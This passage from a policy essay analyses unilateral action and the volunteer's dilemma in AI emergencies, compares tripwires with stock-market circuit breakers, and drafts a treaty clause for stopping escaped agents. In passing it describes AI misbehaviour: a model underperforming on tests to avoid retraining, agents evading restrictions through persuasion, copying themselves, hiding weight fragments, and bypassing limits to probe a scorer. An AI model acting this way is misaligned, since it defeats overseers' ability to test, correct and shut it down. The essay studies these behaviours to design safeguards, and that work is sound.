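Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence before deciding, hold a majority vote, or follow an existing law that assigns the decision to someone. Each actor can also be more cautious. In one version of the model, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. This works without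 communication, but each actor has to know roughly how many others could act.

The vote raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to act may vote, millions of people who would suffer the consequences have no say. The philosophers also see a case for excluding a country that plans to act whatever the result, since it would influence the others without giving anything up.

A serious objection to this caution is that acting alone has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better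 than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.

For AI emergencies, rules that treat warnings and shutdowns differently would resolve part of this disagreement. Anyone should be free to give a warning, because a mistaken one usually wastes only a few hours of other people's time. The case for requiring a second opinion is stronger for shutdowns, since a mistaken one can cut off a service that people need.

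### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes everyone agrees that something must be done and still nobody does it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to help the whole group, but only those who volunteer bear the burden.

Suppose several cloud companies see the same escaped agents, and any of them could stop the attack by cutting a connection they all use. Each company gains U if somebody acts, but the one that acts also loses K, which is smaller than U, because its customers complain. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same calculation for people deciding whether to help an injured person out of a building.

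A company that acts always gets U − K. If it waits instead, it gets U if at least one other company acts, and nothing otherwise. If each company waits with probability q, the chance that all N − 1 others wait is q^(N − 1), so waiting gets it U × (1 − q^(N − 1)) on average.

If acting were clearly better, every company would act, and each would then prefer to leave it to the others. If waiting were clearly better, none would act, and each would then prefer to step in. In the equilibrium where all the companies behave alike, the two choices must therefore be worth the same:

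U − K = U × (1 − q^(N − 1))

This simplifies to q^(N − 1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)). The chance that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself N times:

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N − 1))

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Number of actors | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards K/U, here 20 percent, because each potential volunteer relies more on the others.

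Experiments support only half of this. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern in the wider research. One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave most members of a group $10 and let any of them give up $1 or $4 to help a member who had received nothing. Between 15 and 36 percent were eager to be the one who helped, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. Companies have lawyers and shareholders to consider, so they may be less eager than students in a laboratory.

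Small differences between the actors also help them settle who should act. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students play a game in which a thief could take 50 units from each of several victims. Any one victim could recover everybody's money by paying 25 units, but in some groups the price was 35 for all but one of them. Those groups learned, without talking, to leave the job to the victim with the lower price, and with practice this worked as well with five victims as with two.

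This supports naming a first responder in advance, preferably the one for whom acting is the smallest burden. For an escaped agent, that is usually the developer or the company hosting it. Sharing the burden may also help. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) shows that if the burden on each volunteer shrinks as more people join in, and is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to act than a small one.

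### When each model fits

The curse warns against too much action and the dilemma against too little, so they seem to call for opposite remedies. The main difference is whether the one who acts suffers for it. The curse applies when actors disagree about whether a step is right and the one taking it would suffer little, as when a government considers switching off a foreign company's model. The dilemma applies when they agree that a step is necessary but whoever takes it will suffer for it, as when a developer considers stopping its own profitable service.

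In the same incident, several governments may be too ready to block a rival's model while its developer and the cloud companies wait for one another to act. Permission to act alone would reduce the waiting but make mistaken blocks more likely. It would be better to give the developer or its cloud host a duty to act, and to require foreign governments to confirm the evidence before blocking the model.

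The curse also applies to releasing a model. If five developers each judge whether a dangerous kind of model is safe enough to release, the most optimistic one may release it even if the other four would not. If all five must then agree before anyone withdraws it, that same developer can also block the withdrawal.

### What goes wrong with fixed tripwires

The most obvious weakness of fixed tripwires is that they can miss dangers nobody foresaw. Before 2026, a list of dangerous behaviours might well have included a model copying itself, but few people would have thought of agents turning a software store into a message board. Drafters can add a general condition, as governments did for epidemics with four questions about unusual events. Applying such a condition requires judgement, so drafters should say who decides and how quickly. They can also let people intervene when no tripwire has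 been crossed, but require them to explain why afterwards.

Another problem is that developers and AI agents can stop just short of the line. If a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a developer can plan one of 9.9 × 10^23. An agent barred from the internet might persuade an employee to look something up for it. Setting the line some way below the point of danger makes near misses less harmful. Counting related runs or actions together makes it harder to divide a forbidden act into permitted pieces, though both changes also catch more harmless work.

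Tests can be gamed, because the developer may know the questions and the model may know it is being tested. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research let models discover that a high score in arithmetic would lead to retraining that removed the skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave many more wrong answers. A capable model could stay below a tripwire in the same way. A developer can also keep a model's score low without cheating openly, by prompting it badly or giving it too little time.

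Capability tests are harder to game when outside testers use unpublished questions. Event tripwires also help, since a model that hides its ability in a test may still leave traces in logs when it uses that ability. Developers would have to keep those logs where agents cannot alter them. But an event tripwire can't prevent the first harmful use, so capability tests are still needed.

A company that revises its threshold whenever a new model comes close may never cross one. Some critics therefore argue for retroactive if-then commitments. They ask what a careful person would have promised in 2020, such as pausing development if a system deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Researchers have since observed behaviour like this in experiments, so these critics want developers to act as though they had made that promise. They accept that some cases are ambiguous, but think the possibility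 that a system is dangerous is enough to justify a pause.

This argument is a useful check on convenient forgetting, but it is weaker as a rule because nobody agreed to these promises and the critics choose them with hindsight. A person in 2020 might also have meant something more alarming than deception in a staged experiment. And if development could resume only once safety researchers agreed on the safeguards, the most cautious researcher might decide for everyone, which is the form of the unilateralist's curse in which one person can block the rest.

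Some changes to tripwires are justified. The first market-wide trading halts in the United States depended on how many points the Dow Jones share index had fallen. By October 1997, share prices had risen so far that a drop of 550 points, enough to close the market for the day, was only about 7 percent. Regulators then switched to percentages. AI thresholds measured in computing power can become outdated similarly. The danger comes from changes that a company makes alone, during an incident or just before it crosses a threshold, so an agreement can require companies to publish their reasons and wait before a change takes effect.

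### Trading halts in New York and China

Stock markets offer some of the best evidence on automatic tripwires, because the condition is a public number and the response is the same each time. US regulators introduced automatic trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, as described by the SEC, the US market regulator, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither of these halts applies at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

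*2020 hindsight* (von Althann, Alessi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trading halts had occurred on only one day before 2020, in 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days. The market did not go on to fall 13 percent on any of them.

According to DerivSource, the exchanges' industry group found that, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. The group represents the organisations that run the halts, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. The halts gave people time to think but did not remove their reasons for selling, and on two of the four days the market closed well below the level at which trading had stopped.

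The American rules have changed when they seemed to fail. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow lost about 9 percent before recovering most of it within minutes. Trading continued because the first threshold for a halt was then 10 percent. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a blog post by a US exchange, describes a consensus that a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

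The exchanges examined the events of 2020 in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Under a 2022 SEC order, they must report within six months of any halt. They must also review the circuit-breaker system after a fall of 5 percent, so they study near misses, which are much more common than halts.

China's experience was very different. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies. A 5 percent move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it closed after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported that the government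 suspended the breaker that night, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

China's securities regulator said the breaker had made prices more volatile, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. A likely explanation is a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell once the index had fallen 5 percent because they knew that a further 2 percent fall would stop them from selling until the next day. Researchers still disagree about whether this effect was real. The American thresholds are 6 and 7 percentage points apart, so the market can fall further after a first halt before trading stops again. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* noted that critics also thought the Chinese limits were too tight.

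An AI tripwire could produce a similar rush. If developers expect a ban on large training runs once a model passes some test, they may hurry to finish theirs first. A capable agent that expects a shutdown might copy its files elsewhere. A brief first response with a clear way to resume gives people less reason to rush. The comparison is limited, though, because the developer often holds the only evidence about its system, while everybody can see a share index, and because a short trading halt rarely endangers anyone's life.

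### Automatic stops and authorised escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic stops for some emergencies and human decisions for others. It distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely for people to keep up, from adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control.

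For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers like those in stock markets, power grids and nuclear reactors. The breakers would automatically separate systems that are driving each other out of control, and let people restart them once the cause is clear. If a breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the systems should disconnect. He thinks governments and companies could install such breakers now without much political difficulty.

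For adversarial incidents, he wants a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each of which someone with enough authority must approve. A hostile system can adapt to a breaker, and it may return if people reconnect it too soon. For example, it might hide pieces of its weights on many home computers and leave behind a program that reassembles them when restrictions end. Each measure should therefore stay in place until investigators confirm that the threat is gone.

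Gruetzemacher also grades responses by how much disruption they cause. The lowest level isolates one system or at most one data centre, the next shuts down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the highest cuts off power and other critical infrastructure, which could endanger billions of people. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the highest level because a false alarm would be catastrophic. This agrees with the error-rate example, where the case for letting one alarm trigger a response depended on a mistake doing little harm.

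It is hard to tell an accident from a hostile act while an incident is under way. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification, and he accepts that the two types can overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deliberately bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how a test's scorer worked. A responder could have spent hours deciding which type of incident this was.

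Speed matters most in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. It would be safer to stop the system automatically in both types of incident and let investigators decide afterwards how long the stop should last. Humans would then have to authorise anything beyond the first, narrow stop, but that stop would not have to wait for their approval.

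### A clause for an AI agreement

The following clause is for an invented agreement among five countries, each with a national AI safety institute. Its time limits are guesses that the members would need to test in drills.

1. Condition: The clause applies when an AI agent runs commands on a computer without its owner's permission, or when a model's weights run on a computer that the developer has not registered. Nobody has to prove intent. Any two institutes may apply the clause to another event that they consider equally dangerous.
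2. First stop: Anyone may report such an event, and developers and hosting companies must report it to all five institutes within an hour of finding it. The developer immediately stops the agents involved and preserves their logs.
3. Deadline: The institute in the developer's country decides within four hours of the report whether the condition has occurred. Two other institutes may overrule it if they have examined separate evidence.
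4. Default rule: If the institute confirms the event or does not decide in time, the developer suspends all agents that use the same model. The wider suspension ends after 72 hours unless three institutes extend it. The agents involved in the event stay off until an institute clears them.
5. Acting alone: If the attack continues after the deadline, a country under attack may suspend the agents' accounts on servers in another member country for up to 48 hours. It may do so at once if lives are in danger and the hosting company has not responded. Hosting companies provide the necessary access in advance. The country may not use force, delete data or interfere with other customers, and it must tell all members as it begins.
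6. Review: Independent experts publish a report within 30 days. A country that acted carelessly pays for the damage it caused, while a common fund covers reasonable mistakes. The experts also review near misses every year.
7. Changes: Members may change the condition only by publishing their reasons three months ahead, and no change applies to an incident already under way.

In the hospital case from the earlier sections, suppose all three countries have signed. At 1 a.m. technicians in A find agents disabling patient records, and A's institute alerts the others. The developer in B stops the agents on its own computers, but others are running from copied weights on a rented server in C. Because patients are in danger, A calls the hosting company, gets no answer and suspends the agents' accounts itself at 1:20. B's institute has still said nothing at 5 a.m., so the developer must suspend every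 agent that uses the model. By then the attack has stopped, and the agents do not come back online if B's institute stays silent.

The clause addresses both group problems. The developer has a duty to act first, and the common fund keeps a country from bearing the whole cost of an honest mistake. The most drastic step one country may take alone is short, reversible and limited to the accounts involved. The longer a wider measure lasts, the more institutes must agree to it, although silence is enough to start the 72-hour suspension.

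That exception also leaves the clause open to abuse. Someone could plant false logs to make a competitor's agents look guilty, and the competitor would lose up to three days of business if its institute were slow. Two other institutes could end the suspension sooner by checking separate evidence, but a skilled forger might deceive them as well. The clause gives A no permission to touch a server in a country that has not signed. A could only block the traffic at its own border, ask for help, or enter the server anyway and plead necessity.
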